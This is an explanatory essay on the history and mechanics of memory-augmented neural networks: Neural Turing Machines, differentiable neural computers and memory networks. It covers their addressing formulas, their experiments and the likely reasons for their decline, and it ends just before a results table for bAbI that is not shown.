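# Why differentiable computers faded and what that implies for forecasting architectures

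## What a differentiable computer is

A differentiable computer is a neural network joined to parts that come from ordinary computers, such as a memory to read and write, a stack, or a set of programs to call. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, trains all or nearly all of the machine, including the part that controls where it reads and what it calls. Researchers built many such machines between 2014 and about 2018, several of the best known at Google DeepMind. Then the Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's large language models, became dominant, and leading systems stopped using differentiable computers. They faded only in that sense, since no result refuted the ideas behind them and several survive in other forms.

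### The copy task

Copying is the simplest problem that shows what the designs were for. A network receives a list of random vectors one at a time, then a marker for the end of the list, and must output the list in order without further input. A programmer could solve this with a few lines of code that work for a list of any length.

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) first tested their new design, a network with 128 memory slots, on copying lists of vectors. Each vector held eight random bits. The training lists had 1 to 20 vectors, and the interesting question was how well the network would copy longer lists.

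The usual tool for such a job in 2014 was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward. Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, write this as h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that step, and f is a learned function that is the same at every step. Everything the network retains about the list has to fit into h, whose size the designer fixes before training. A list of 20 random eight-bit vectors contains 160 bits and a list of 120 contains 960, and random bits can't be compressed. A few hundred real numbers could in principle hold that much, but the network also has to learn an encoding that still works at positions beyond those it was trained on. Training on lists of up to 20 vectors does nothing to favour such an encoding over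 one that fails at 21.

That is roughly what happened. The comparison network was an LSTM, the best-known kind of recurrent network, with three stacked layers. It copied lists of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. The longer the list, the fewer vectors it copied correctly before going wrong. The Neural Turing Machine copied lists of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 it repeated one vector, which put every later vector one place late, so the copy scored badly even though it looked nearly correct.

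The researchers then looked at where the machine had been reading and writing. It wrote each vector to a slot, moved along by one, jumped back to the first slot when the end marker arrived, and read the slots off in order. This procedure works for a list of any length until the list outgrows the 128 slots and new writes start to replace old ones. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation, and it was the main thing the designers hoped to get from an external memory, a table of vectors kept apart from the network's weights. Adding slots to the table also adds no weights, whereas the number of weights in an LSTM rises with the square of the number of hidden units.

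These were small experiments by the design's own inventors, who called them preliminary. Still, the gap on long lists was wide, and the read and write patterns plausibly explained it.

### Learning by small steps

Gradient descent begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and calculates for each weight how the error would change if that weight changed very slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process, often millions of times. The method depends on the error changing smoothly as the weights change.

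The starting weights and the order of the training data are random, and a number called the random seed fixes both. Two runs of the same design with different seeds therefore end with different weights. This hardly matters if the design is stable, but an unstable design may solve the task with one seed and make no progress with another, so a single good run is weak evidence that the design works.

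Recurrent networks add a difficulty. An error at step 100 may come from something the network did at step 1, so the error signal has to travel back through every step in between, a process called backpropagation through time. Each step multiplies the signal by some factor, so over a hundred steps the signal either vanishes or explodes. For example, 0.9 to the hundredth power is about 0.00003, while 1.1 to the hundredth power is nearly 14,000.

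Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to ease this problem. In the simplified form that Graves and colleagues give, the new state equals the old state plus a gated input, x(t+1) = x(t) + g·i(t), where the gate g controls how much of the input i is added. The old state is multiplied by one at each step, so the signal doesn't fade. This made LSTMs good enough for speech recognition and translation, but the size of their state was still fixed.

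### Why the memory has to be blurry

An ordinary computer reads one address at a time. Suppose a network, called the controller, operated a memory the same way, by scoring each slot and reading the one with the highest score. If three slots hold the numbers 4, 10 and 1, and the first slot has the top score, the output is 4. Suppose the right answer is 10. Raising the second slot's score slightly changes neither the output nor the error, so the slope is zero. Raising it far enough makes the output jump from 4 to 10, but the slope is undefined at the jump. The gradient therefore gives no information about which slot was the right one, and gradient descent can't learn to choose it.

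*Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) describes the solution as reading and writing everywhere at every step, "just to different extents". This is soft addressing, as opposed to choosing a single slot. To read, the machine turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and returns the weighted average of the slots' contents. If three slots hold 4, 10 and 1, and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the read returns 0.7×4 + 0.2×10 + 0.1×1 = 4.9.

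The read now has a slope with respect to each slot's score. When the softmax function turns scores into weightings, as is usual, the slope for slot i is w_i × (m_i − r), where w_i is the slot's weighting, m_i its content and r the current read. For the second slot that is 0.2 × (10 − 4.9), or about +1.0, and for the other two it is about −0.6 and −0.4. Since the answer should be higher than 4.9, gradient descent raises the second score and lowers the others, and over many steps the weighting concentrates on the right slot. Writing works the same way, with every slot changing in proportion to its weighting.

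In the same formula, the signal to each slot is multiplied by its weighting w_i, so a slot whose weighting is close to zero gets almost no signal, even when it holds exactly the right content. Learning where to look can therefore still be difficult, even though soft addressing makes it possible.

With soft addressing, every read touches every slot, so the computation grows in proportion to the memory, as Olah and Carter pointed out. The alternative is to keep the hard choice and use reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries one slot, receives a reward or none, and adjusts. Zaremba and Sutskever trained Neural Turing Machines this way in 2015. But a machine trained this way learns only from the choices it tried, while soft addressing gives every choice some weight and combines the results, so most designers preferred it.

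### Variables, and an objection from 1988

The designers had a broader motive than copying lists. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) argued that separating the processor from memory, as a conventional computer does, lets storage expand and lets a program treat the contents of memory as variables. The program can then run the same procedure on different data by reading from a different address. They considered it "a major liability" that an ordinary neural network mixes computation and memory in its weights and activity.

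*Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) explains to general readers that variables are temporary placeholders and that data structures, such as a family tree or the map of the London Underground, are variables linked to other variables. Wayne and Graves hoped for a machine that could learn to build and navigate such structures on its own.

An old argument about whether neural networks could model thought at all lay behind this. In 1988, the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that they could not, at least in the form then popular. A network might represent "John loves Mary" by switching on three features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. Adding "Bill hates Sally" brings the total to six, but the same six would be on for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because no feature records which people go with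 which verb. One could add a separate feature for every combination of person, role and verb, but then the number of features would approach the number of sentences in the language.

Graves and his colleagues called this the problem of variable binding, the assignment of a particular item to a particular slot in a structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn also complained that expanding a neural network's memory makes it a different machine, because adding units changes the connections. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, remains the same machine when it is given more tape.

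An external memory largely answers the second complaint, since the 2016 design could move to a larger memory after training without being retrained. For binding, a slot with an address gives the network a place to store Mary, though the network still has to learn to use it that way. The critics probably would not have been satisfied by any of this. They had already granted that a network could implement a Turing machine but denied that it would then still be a rival theory of the mind, so a neural network with a tape attached looks more like a concession to them than a rebuttal.

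That hardly matters for engineering. Researchers already knew that recurrent networks can in principle simulate any program, given the right weights. In 2014, they hoped that adding a memory would make those weights easier to find.

### From the first stacks to the Transformer

The idea was older than the excitement about it.

- **1989–1993:** Williams and Zipser gave a network a memory tape in 1989, and Sun and colleagues gave one a stack in 1990 and 1993, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019).
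- **October 2014:** The Neural Turing Machine appeared, and in the same month Weston, Chopra and Bordes published Memory Networks, another approach to similar problems.
- **2015:** Differentiable stacks and queues followed, along with machines that worked by pointers and machines that called programs. The Neural GPU, the Neural Random-Access Machine, the Neural Programmer and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter all came out in November alone.
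- **October 2016:** DeepMind published the differentiable neural computer, the successor to the Neural Turing Machine, in *Nature*. A month earlier Olah and Carter, both at Google Brain, had guessed that networks with such additions would be important "over the coming years".
- **2017:** The Transformer arrived. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, describe its layers as a differentiable neural computer without the recurrent controller and without any erasing or overwriting.

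The *Nature* paper best marks the peak, because it was the last major statement of the idea from a large laboratory. The end is harder to date, because the work thinned out but never quite stopped. In 2018, Kant's *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* still called the wider field of program-writing networks "a rapidly growing discipline". That July, nearly four years after the original Neural Turing Machine, Collier and Beel released a version stable enough for others to use, described in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*. Much of the later work also tried to fix problems in existing designs. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (2024) cites papers from 2018 to 2022 that tried to make the differentiable neural computer more robust, better at freeing memory or better at generalising.

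Meanwhile, interest in memory shifted to Transformers. The review *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025) dates the first Transformers with explicit memory management to 2019–2021.

### Three explanations for the decline

**Trainability** is how reliably ordinary gradient descent finds a good solution for a design. On this account, differentiable computers failed because gradient descent seldom found one. Kant judged the Neural Turing Machine "significantly harder to train" than simpler networks that also used soft selection, and found the same of its successor. Tang and Xie attribute the difficulty to the machine having to learn how to update its internal state and, at the same time, when to write, change or erase its memory. If poor trainability is the main reason the designs failed, better training methods should have revived them.

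**Hardware fit** is how well a design's operations suit the chips in use, which are best at large matrix multiplications done in parallel. Each step of a differentiable computer has to wait for the one before. Its bookkeeping can also take a lot of memory and computation. The 2016 design keeps a table of which slot it wrote after which, and as *Neural Attention Memory* (2023) notes, the resources this table needs grow with the square of the number of slots, so a thousand slots need a million entries. If poor hardware fit explains why the designs faded, more efficient operations should have brought them back.

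**Benchmark incentives** are the influence of popular tests on what researchers build, publish and fund. Differentiable computers did best at copying, sorting and similar exercises, while translation and other language tasks drew more attention. At the end of 2019, the survey *Neural Machine Translation* reported that research on network-operated memories was still mostly confined to synthetic problems. If the choice of tests held these designs back, tests that really need a writable memory should have revived them. Trying them on the popular tests did not help. In *Memory-Augmented Neural Networks for Machine Translation*, Collier and Beel (2019) tested several such networks on two language pairs. The networks matched an ordinary network with attention on Vietnamese to English and scored 0.3 to 1.9 points lower on Romanian to English in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

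The explanations are compatible and can be hard to tell apart. Soft addressing gets its gradient by touching every slot, so it solves a training problem but creates a hardware problem. A slow design also gets fewer trials. A team that can run only three seeds instead of thirty, and a handful of settings instead of hundreds, may well conclude that the design is impossible to train.

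## The Neural Turing Machine and the differentiable neural computer

The Neural Turing Machine consists of a controller, a memory of N slots with M numbers in each, and one or more heads that read or write. The controller can be an LSTM or a feedforward network, which carries no state between steps. At each step, the controller receives the current input and what the heads read at the previous step. It outputs an answer and, for each head, a set of control numbers that determine the head's weighting over the slots.

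### From control numbers to an address

Graves and colleagues built up the weighting in four operations. The head begins with content-based addressing, which chooses slots by how closely their contents match a key. The controller emits the key k, and the head scores every slot M(i) against it:

c(i) = exp(β·K[k, M(i)]) / Σ_j exp(β·K[k, M(j)])

K is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The controller also outputs the strength β, which sets how much of the weighting goes to the best match. Suppose one of 128 slots matches the key exactly and the rest score 0. With β = 1 the matching slot gets about 2% of the weighting, and with β = 10 it gets over 99%.

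Next, the head mixes this result with its own weighting from the previous step, using a gate g between 0 and 1:

w_g(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w_prev(i)

The head moves to the location found by the search when g = 1 and stays where it was when g = 0.

Then comes location-based addressing, which chooses slots by position. The controller emits a small set of shift weights s, for example one each for moving back a slot, staying put and moving forward a slot. The head slides its weighting accordingly, wrapping round at the end of the memory:

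w_s(i) = Σ_j w_g(j)·s(i − j)

Graves and his colleagues justified this step with the example of multiplication. A procedure for x × y has to work for any values of x and y, so it must find them by where they are stored. Content lookup could be enough if each slot included its own address in its contents, but in practice they found the built-in shift essential for some kinds of generalisation.

Shifting blurs the address. Suppose the shift weights are 0.1 for one slot back, 0.8 for staying put and 0.1 for one slot forward, and the head starts with all its weight on a single slot. After one step the weights around that slot are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. After two steps the peak is 0.8×0.8 + 0.1×0.1 + 0.1×0.1 = 0.66, and after three it is 0.56. By the twentieth step it is about 0.2, and a read returns a blend of about nine neighbouring slots.

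The last operation, sharpening, is there to undo this. It raises every weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales the results to add up to one:

w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σ_j w_s(j)^γ

Sharpening with γ = 2 after the first step raises the peak from 0.8 to 0.64 / (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.01), or about 0.97. If the head sharpens this way after every step, the peak settles near 0.96.

Sharpening makes training harder because a slot with almost no weighting gets almost no error signal. The machine therefore does best with vague addresses early in training and exact ones later. The controller outputs both β and γ, so gradient descent has to find the right values for them without a set schedule, while also training the rest of the machine.

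### Reading, erasing and adding

A read returns the weighted average of the slots, r = Σ_i w(i)·M(i). A write has two halves, modelled on the gates of the LSTM. The controller emits an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a, and every slot changes as follows:

M(i) ← M(i)·(1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a

If a slot holds the number 5 and is written to with a weighting of 0.9, an erase value of 1 and an add value of 3, its new content is 5×0.1 + 0.9×3 = 3.2, so a tenth of the old number remains. The same write also changes a neighbouring slot that holds 8 and has a weighting of 0.05, lowering it to 7.75. A write removes a slot's old content completely only when the weighting and the erase value are both exactly 1. These small errors matter little in a single write but can build up over a long run.

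If each memory slot holds 20 numbers and there are three possible shifts, a write head needs 66 control numbers at each step: 20 for the key, 20 to erase, 20 to add, and 6 for the strength, gate, shifts and sharpening. Most of them must be roughly right at the same time for the procedure to be useful. If the machine writes correctly but reads from the wrong place, the output is wrong, and the error signal does little to reinforce the correct writing.

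### What the 2014 machine learned

On the copy task, the Neural Turing Machine moved its head along the memory slots by shifting and returned it to the start with a content lookup. The version with a feedforward controller had 17,162 weights, while the LSTM it was compared with had 1,352,969, about 79 times as many.

The original Neural Turing Machine wrongly repeated one vector when it copied a list of 120, but this error was not a limit of the design. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, retrained the same architecture on lists of up to 20 vectors and tested it on 10,000 random lists of 120. The trained network miscopied only 36 lists, each by a single bit. Gradient descent can therefore find a nearly perfect copying procedure in this architecture, though one successful network doesn't show how often it will.

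A variant of the task required the model to output the list a specified number of times, followed by an end marker. The LSTM also learned this within the training range of up to ten vectors and ten repeats, but outside that range it failed on both longer lists and more repeats. The Neural Turing Machine's external memory helped it handle longer lists, but it still failed to count the additional repeats, and it produced the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues attributed this to their supplying the repeat count as a single scaled number, which doesn't extend easily beyond the values seen in training. Aleš found the same weakness. When the lists were doubled to 20 vectors, 78 of 10,000 outputs contained an error, compared with 4,418 when the repeats were doubled to 20.

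**Associative recall** tested whether a network could use one stored item to retrieve another. The network received two to six items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then received one of them again and had to output the item that had followed it. The Neural Turing Machine got close to zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. With a feedforward controller, the Neural Turing Machine was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the training maximum, and its average loss on lists of 15 was still under one bit per list.

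The researchers could also see how it did this. At the end of each item, the controller wrote a compressed summary of the item into a slot. When the query arrived, it computed the same summary again, found the matching slot by content, and moved one slot along to where the next item began. The controller learned this small program, which combines the two forms of addressing, without anyone writing it.

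**Sorting** was less impressive. The input was 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and the target was the top 16 in order. The researchers chose 16 partly to see whether the machine would learn heap sort, a standard algorithm that compares pairs of items. Instead it wrote each vector to a position roughly proportional to its priority and then read the slots in order. This is neat but relies on priorities spread over a range known in advance, and it would presumably have trouble if many of them fell close together. Both versions of the machine clearly beat the LSTM during training. With a feedforward controller, though, the best result required eight read heads, eight write heads and 508,305 weights, more than the LSTM's 384,424.

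The task that most resembled language modelling gave the Neural Turing Machine its smallest gain over the LSTM. The network had to predict a sequence of 200 bits one by one. Each sequence was generated from a random table giving the chance that the next bit would be 1 after every possible run of five bits. A network with a memory can count what has followed each run so far, and the Neural Turing Machine appears to have done roughly that. Its lead was significant but small, and it never quite matched the best possible predictor. One toy experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that an advantage on copying and recall need not carry over to prediction, which was where the field was heading.

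### What the differentiable neural computer added

By 2016 the same group had identified three weaknesses in how the Neural Turing Machine managed its memory. Nothing prevented one block of data from overwriting another. The machine could not mark a slot as free for reuse, so long inputs could fill the memory. It also preserved the order of its writes only while it moved through neighbouring slots, and when the write head jumped elsewhere, it lost the link between what it wrote before and after the jump. The differentiable neural computer kept content lookup but replaced the shifting between neighbouring slots with two new mechanisms.

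**Usage-based allocation** finds an empty slot to write to. Graves and colleagues gave each slot a usage u between 0 and 1. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and after reading a slot the controller can open a "free gate" that lowers it. The machine sorts the slots from least to most used and gives each a weight of (1 − u) times the product of the usages of the slots ahead of it. With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all the writing goes to the emptiest slot. If every slot is full, the weights are all zero and the machine has to free something first. In one test, a network with ten slots copied ten short sequences, 50 vectors in total, by freeing each slot as soon as it had read it.

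**The temporal link matrix** L is an N × N matrix that records the order of writing. The entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if slot i was the next one written after slot j. If the machine writes to slot 7, then slot 2, then slot 5, L[2, 7] and L[5, 2] are close to 1. A read head moves forward by multiplying its weighting by L, which takes it from slot 7 to slot 2 and then to slot 5. Multiplying by the transpose of L moves it backward. The slots no longer have to be adjacent for the head to follow the sequence. At each step, the controller sets the proportions in which the forward weighting, the backward weighting and a content lookup are mixed.

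Because of the sort, the machine is not quite differentiable everywhere, despite its name. If the two emptiest slots in memory have usages of 0.50 and 0.51, the first gets a weight of 0.50 and the second 0.245. If the first slot's usage then rises to 0.52, the two swap places in the sorted list, and the first slot's weight drops abruptly to about 0.245. The gradient is undefined at such a jump. Graves and his colleagues ignored the jumps when they computed gradients, because the jumps "do not seem to be relevant to learning". Their good results support this claim, but it rests on experience with small memories and has not been proved.

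The new parts also had weaknesses. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) identified three by inspecting the internals of trained networks.

- The blur came back. The 2016 design had dropped the sharpening step, and following the links means multiplying by L again and again. If each hop passes 90% of the weight to the right slot, only about 35% is left there after ten hops. In one trained network the links had become so blurred that the controller relied on content lookup alone.
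- Freeing a slot lowered its usage figure but left its contents in place, so a content lookup could still find old data that the machine had supposedly discarded.
- Content lookup compares the key with the whole slot, including the part the machine is trying to retrieve. If a slot has 20 numbers of equal size and the controller knows only one of them, even a perfect match scores 1/√20, or about 0.22, and the data around it can swamp the tag.

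Their simple repairs were to wipe a slot when freeing it, let the controller mask the unknown part of a key, and sharpen the link weights by raising them to a learned power, much as the 2014 machine had done. On a long version of the repeated copy task, which the original could not solve, wiping and sharpening together brought the error to zero, though sharpening made associative recall worse. Nobody published these fixes for about two and a half years, which fits the view that the machine's early difficulties came partly from faults in a complicated design and only partly from soft addressing in general.

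### Maps and family trees

The main 2016 experiments used graphs, which are sets of points joined by labelled connections. Graves and colleagues generated random graphs by scattering points in a square and connecting each to its nearest neighbours. They labelled the points and connections with random numbers so that the network could not memorise any particular graph in its weights. The network received the graph as a shuffled list of triples (from, to, connection), then a query, which it had to answer from memory. After training, the researchers tested it on two graphs it had never seen: a map of the interchange stations in the centre of the London Underground, and an invented family tree.

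In the traversal task, each query gave a starting point and a list of connections to follow. For example, a query could start at Bond Street and follow the Central line for one stop, the Circle line for four and the Jubilee line for two. The differentiable neural computer averaged 98.8% on the last and hardest lesson after about a million training examples. The best LSTM from an extensive search over settings averaged 37% on the first lesson after almost two million examples, and never got past it. The differentiable neural computer also scored 98.8% on random seven-step journeys on the Underground map.

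The weightings show that the machine wrote each triple into its own slot as it arrived. When it answered, one read head followed the temporal links through the list of instructions, while another searched by content with a key such as "Victoria, northbound Victoria line, destination unknown" and retrieved the complete triple. For this task, the machine needed its memory mainly to hold the input for later retrieval. A design that kept every input in its own slot, with no learned writing, might have done as well. On the graph tasks, the machine was compared only with the LSTM, so the result shows that some kind of addressable memory was valuable, but not that the memory needed to be writable.

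Finding the route with the fewest steps between two given stations was harder. The machine succeeded on 55.3% of all the four-step routes on the Underground map, and it had considerable help. During training, an ordinary planning program sometimes supplied the correct next move. During the answer, the researchers restricted the output to connections that left the current station. While searching, the machine also wrote to some of the slots that held connections, perhaps to mark the ones it had visited. A writable memory should be most valuable for this kind of use, but the machine still got nearly half the answers wrong.

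The network may have struggled partly because it had too few planning steps. The original researchers gave it ten between the question and the answer, however large the graph was. In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum and colleagues trained the same design on graphs of up to 75 connections and varied the number of steps. With ten, the network did poorly on larger graphs, and adding steps after training did not help, because it worked only with about 5 to 15. With one planning step for each connection, it did much better on graphs beyond the training range. It also kept its answer ready when planning ran longer than needed, which looks more like a procedure that finishes and waits. Even so, a change of random seed could make such a network fail to generalise. Longer planning also lengthens the path of the error signal, and networks were hard to train when the number of steps grew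 with the product of points and connections.

One of the design's main attractions is that its memory can grow after training, but the same experiments showed that on harder tasks someone then has to retune the addressing. In 2016 Graves and his colleagues had trained a network with 256 slots on traversal and found that it made good use of more. Shamshoum and colleagues trained on shortest paths with 200 slots, enlarged the memory to 1,000, and saw accuracy fall to nearly zero for graphs of every size. They blamed content lookup, because the softmax now spread its weight over five times as many slots. Suppose the right slot scores 1, all the others score 0 and the strength β is 8. The right slot gets 94% of the weighting among 200 slots but only 75% among 1,000, and that loss builds up when a machine makes many lookups in a row. Dividing the softmax's inputs by 0.65, which sharpens the result,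 restored most of the accuracy and let the network handle much larger graphs.

The third graph task was inference. The researchers invented 400 relation labels, each standing for a fixed chain of two to five connections, as "maternal great uncle" stands for a chain of parents and siblings. They didn't give the network the chains, so it had to learn them from questions and answers. On the family tree, which was new to the network, it correctly answered 81.8% of the questions about four-step relations, using the same relations it had trained on.

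### The block puzzle

For the last experiment the researchers switched to reinforcement learning. The puzzle was a three-by-three board with up to six numbered blocks. The network first received up to ten goals, each labeled with a letter and containing up to six conditions such as "block 4 left of block 1". It could not move blocks during this phase. Then it received the label of one goal and had to move blocks from column to column until that goal's conditions held. It earned reward for each condition it satisfied. Wayne and Graves compared the stored goals to subroutines that the machine could call on command.

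The differentiable neural computer and the LSTM each had 20 training runs with different seeds, and only the differentiable neural computer completed the series of lessons. With that many runs, a single lucky one is unlikely to explain the difference.

The researchers also tested whether the machine had planned ahead. They trained a simple classifier to predict the machine's first move from what it had written to memory when it received a goal, often long before it could act. The classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing from how common each move was. Graves and colleagues concluded that the machine had decided on its action before writing. The memory may instead have held the goal and enough about the board for the classifier to work out the move itself, but in either case the machine had stored something much more useful than a list of conditions.

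The paper was well received. Yoshua Bengio, who had reviewed it for *Nature*, called the progress "remarkable" in Scientific American's *Google's AI Reasons Its Way around the London Underground*. The same article noted that the method had been shown to work only on artificial problems. In it, Graves suggested that such a system might one day combine two people's Wikipedia pages to work out whether they had lived in the same country at the same time. The computer scientist Herbert Jaeger was less enthusiastic about the design. In IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground*, he called it a "passing snapshot" in a fast sequence of new architectures and one of dozens "popping up all over the place". He expected DeepMind to have something better already. His forecast was roughly right about this particular machine, and it did not depend on a view about soft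 addressing.

### What the training required

The paper's Methods section shows how much work these results took. Graves and colleagues found a curriculum of increasingly difficult lessons "essential" for every experiment except the one on bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories. On the traversal task, the lessons gradually increased the number of points, connections and steps. A network advanced when it solved 90% of its test questions, and on some tasks the researchers had to mix in 10% older material because performance on earlier lessons was declining.

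A curriculum like this needs a problem whose difficulty can be increased gradually. Random graphs and block puzzles work because the program that generates them can control how hard they are. Ordinary text doesn't come sorted by difficulty, and it's hard to say what a model should learn first in order to read a Wikipedia page. The researchers had good reasons to use synthetic tasks, which are easy to produce and interpret. But a design that needs a curriculum will also look best on problems that come with one. Poor trainability therefore partly explains the choice of benchmarks, and the two aren't wholly separate causes.

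The team chose the learning rate and other settings for each experiment through large grid searches, training the network on many combinations and keeping the best. They then trained 20 networks from random starts with those settings. The reported averages therefore include unlucky starts as well as lucky ones, but they describe the design after careful tuning by the people who knew it best. The team also searched extensively for good LSTM settings, so the tuning doesn't undermine the comparison, but it does make it less surprising that outsiders struggled. When an implementation of the older Neural Turing Machine (NTM) came out of an undergraduate thesis in 2018, David Ha of Google Brain responded, "After 4 years, someone finally implemented a stable version of NTM" (quoted in Collier and Beel, 2018, *A Stable Neural Turing Machine (NTM) Implementation*).

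The networks trained on ordinary processors in a single machine. Each processor ran its own copy of the network on its own examples, and the processors updated a shared set of weights one at a time. The use of ordinary processors is weak evidence that the design gains little from graphics chips. The paper gives no reason for the choice, and small networks working on one example at a time would leave most of a graphics chip idle whatever their architecture.

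The clearest sign of difficulty was the small size of the memory, since no experiment needed more than 512 slots. The researchers wrote that real-world data would require "thousands or millions", at which point the memory would hold more information than the controller's weights. They hoped such a system could keep acquiring knowledge without changing its weights. With a million slots, the link matrix would have a trillion entries to update at every step. The team had already tested a shortcut that keeps only the few strongest links for each slot, and it did not hurt performance on copying.

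More efficient links would still leave the problem of finding the right slot. In the example with a strength of 8, that slot would get about 0.3% of the weighting among a million slots. Restoring it to 94% takes a strength of about 16.5. The controller is free to choose that strength but would have to learn to do so, presumably by training with a memory of roughly that size. The group knew that such training took a lot of memory and computation. In the same month that the *Nature* paper appeared, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), a DeepMind team that included Graves and Wayne, wrote that networks with external memories "scale poorly in both space and time".

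## Memory networks and the bAbI test

A memory with millions of slots was already practical in 2014, provided the network didn't have to learn how to write to it. In *Memory Networks*, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) stored 14 million short facts, such as that Milne wrote the Winnie-the-Pooh books, and searched them for answers to questions. The Neural Turing Machine, published the same month, had 128 slots. Scoring all 14 million facts for every question was slow, so Weston and his colleagues sorted words into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning and scored only the facts that shared a cluster with the question. That left about 177,000 facts to score, an 80-fold reduction, and the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

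### Storing everything and reading twice

In its basic form, a memory network stores each input sentence in the next empty slot and never changes it, so nearly all the learning goes into reading from memory. Weston and colleagues mentioned that a fuller version could revise old entries or overwrite the least useful ones, but they had not tried forgetting in their experiments.

In one story, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. The question is where the milk is now, and no single sentence contains the answer. On its first pass, the network scores every sentence against the question and selects "Joe left the milk". On its second pass, it scores every sentence against both the question and the selected sentence, and selects "Joe travelled to the office". It then scores the words in its vocabulary against the question and both selected sentences,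 and answers "office". The network also needs the order of the sentences, because Joe went to the bathroom after he left the milk.

The second pass raised the network's accuracy on the hardest questions about people and objects in this simulated world from 44.4% to 99.9%. An LSTM scored 29.0%.

Each pass picked a single sentence, however, and gradients can't flow through a hard choice like that. The training data therefore had to include labels showing which sentences the network should pick, and few real collections of text come with such labels. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for them by switching to soft addressing. Their network turns each stored sentence into two vectors, m for matching and c for output, and turns the question into a vector u. One read is then:

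p(i) = exp(u·m(i)) / Σ_j exp(u·m(j))

o = Σ_i p(i)·c(i)

As in other soft reads, o is a weighted average of what is stored. The network adds o to u and uses the sum as the question for the next pass. After the last pass, it predicts the answer from the sum. This method of reading is close to the content lookup of the Neural Turing Machine, but without the shifting, sharpening and erasing.

The network learned to chain facts without labels showing which sentences mattered. In one test story, John takes the milk and then moves to the hallway. On its first pass, the trained network put 88% of its weight on the sentence about taking the milk. On the second pass it put all its weight on that sentence, and on the third it put all its weight on the sentence about John's move.

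Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, let the designer store different text for matching and for output. Each slot holds a key, which the network compares with the question, and a value, which goes into the average:

p(i) = exp(q·k(i)) / Σ_j exp(q·k(j))

o = Σ_i p(i)·v(i)

Here q is the vector for the question. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed Blade Runner, the key is "Blade Runner" plus "directed by", which resembles the question, and the value is "Ridley Scott", which resembles the answer. Attention in the Transformer has the same split between keys and values.

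None of these three designs learned to erase anything. The review *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) criticises memory networks for ignoring forgetting and updating, and for needing slots in proportion to the amount of data. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) showed how much this can matter. Its network, EntNet, has a small fixed set of slots and updates them in parallel as it reads, each through its own gate. The paper tested EntNet on stories about two agents moving around a ten-by-ten grid, where the answer can depend on almost every move. In stories of 40 statements, the End-to-End Memory Network got 90% of the locations wrong, even with 38 passes over its memory. The LSTM got 23% wrong and EntNet none. An EntNet trained on stories of up to 20 statements made no errors at 40 statements and got 8% wrong at 80. These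 are the best of five runs on a toy problem, but the gap is large, and the task requires a network to keep revising what it has stored.

### Twenty kinds of question

Most of the competition took place on bAbI, another test from Facebook. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a set of 20 kinds of question about very short stories. A simulation like an old text adventure game produces the stories. Characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down, and a simple grammar turns these events into English sentences. The vocabulary has about 150 words, and a typical task involves four characters, six places and three objects.

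Task 1 needs one sentence from the story, and task 2 needs two, as in the example with the milk. Other tasks require counting what someone is holding, finding a route between rooms, or working out that Gertrude, who is a sheep, is afraid of wolves. Every answer is a single word or a list of words. A network fails a task if it gets more than 5% of the answers wrong, a threshold that Weston and colleagues called arbitrary.

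Each bAbI task is meant to check one skill. Tests with real exam questions or stories tend to require several skills at once, so it is hard to tell which one a failing system lacks. The tasks also come in Hindi and in English with the words scrambled beyond recognition. A good learning method was expected to do about equally well on all three versions, because background knowledge of English was not supposed to help.

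### The race for the lowest error

The original tasks came with 1,000 training questions each, but most researchers soon moved to a version with 10,000. Graves and colleagues published results for the differentiable neural computer in October 2016. It read the stories one word at a time, whereas memory networks received them already divided into sentences. The same month, *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae et al., 2016) reported the best result yet with a sparse version, which reads and writes only a few memory slots at a time. Results for EntNet followed in December. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018) later collected many of the scores.

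The table gives each network's best run, and average runs were often much worse. "Joint" means one network learned all 20 tasks, and "separate" means one network per task. The last column is the average over the other 19 tasks, calculated from the published scores.

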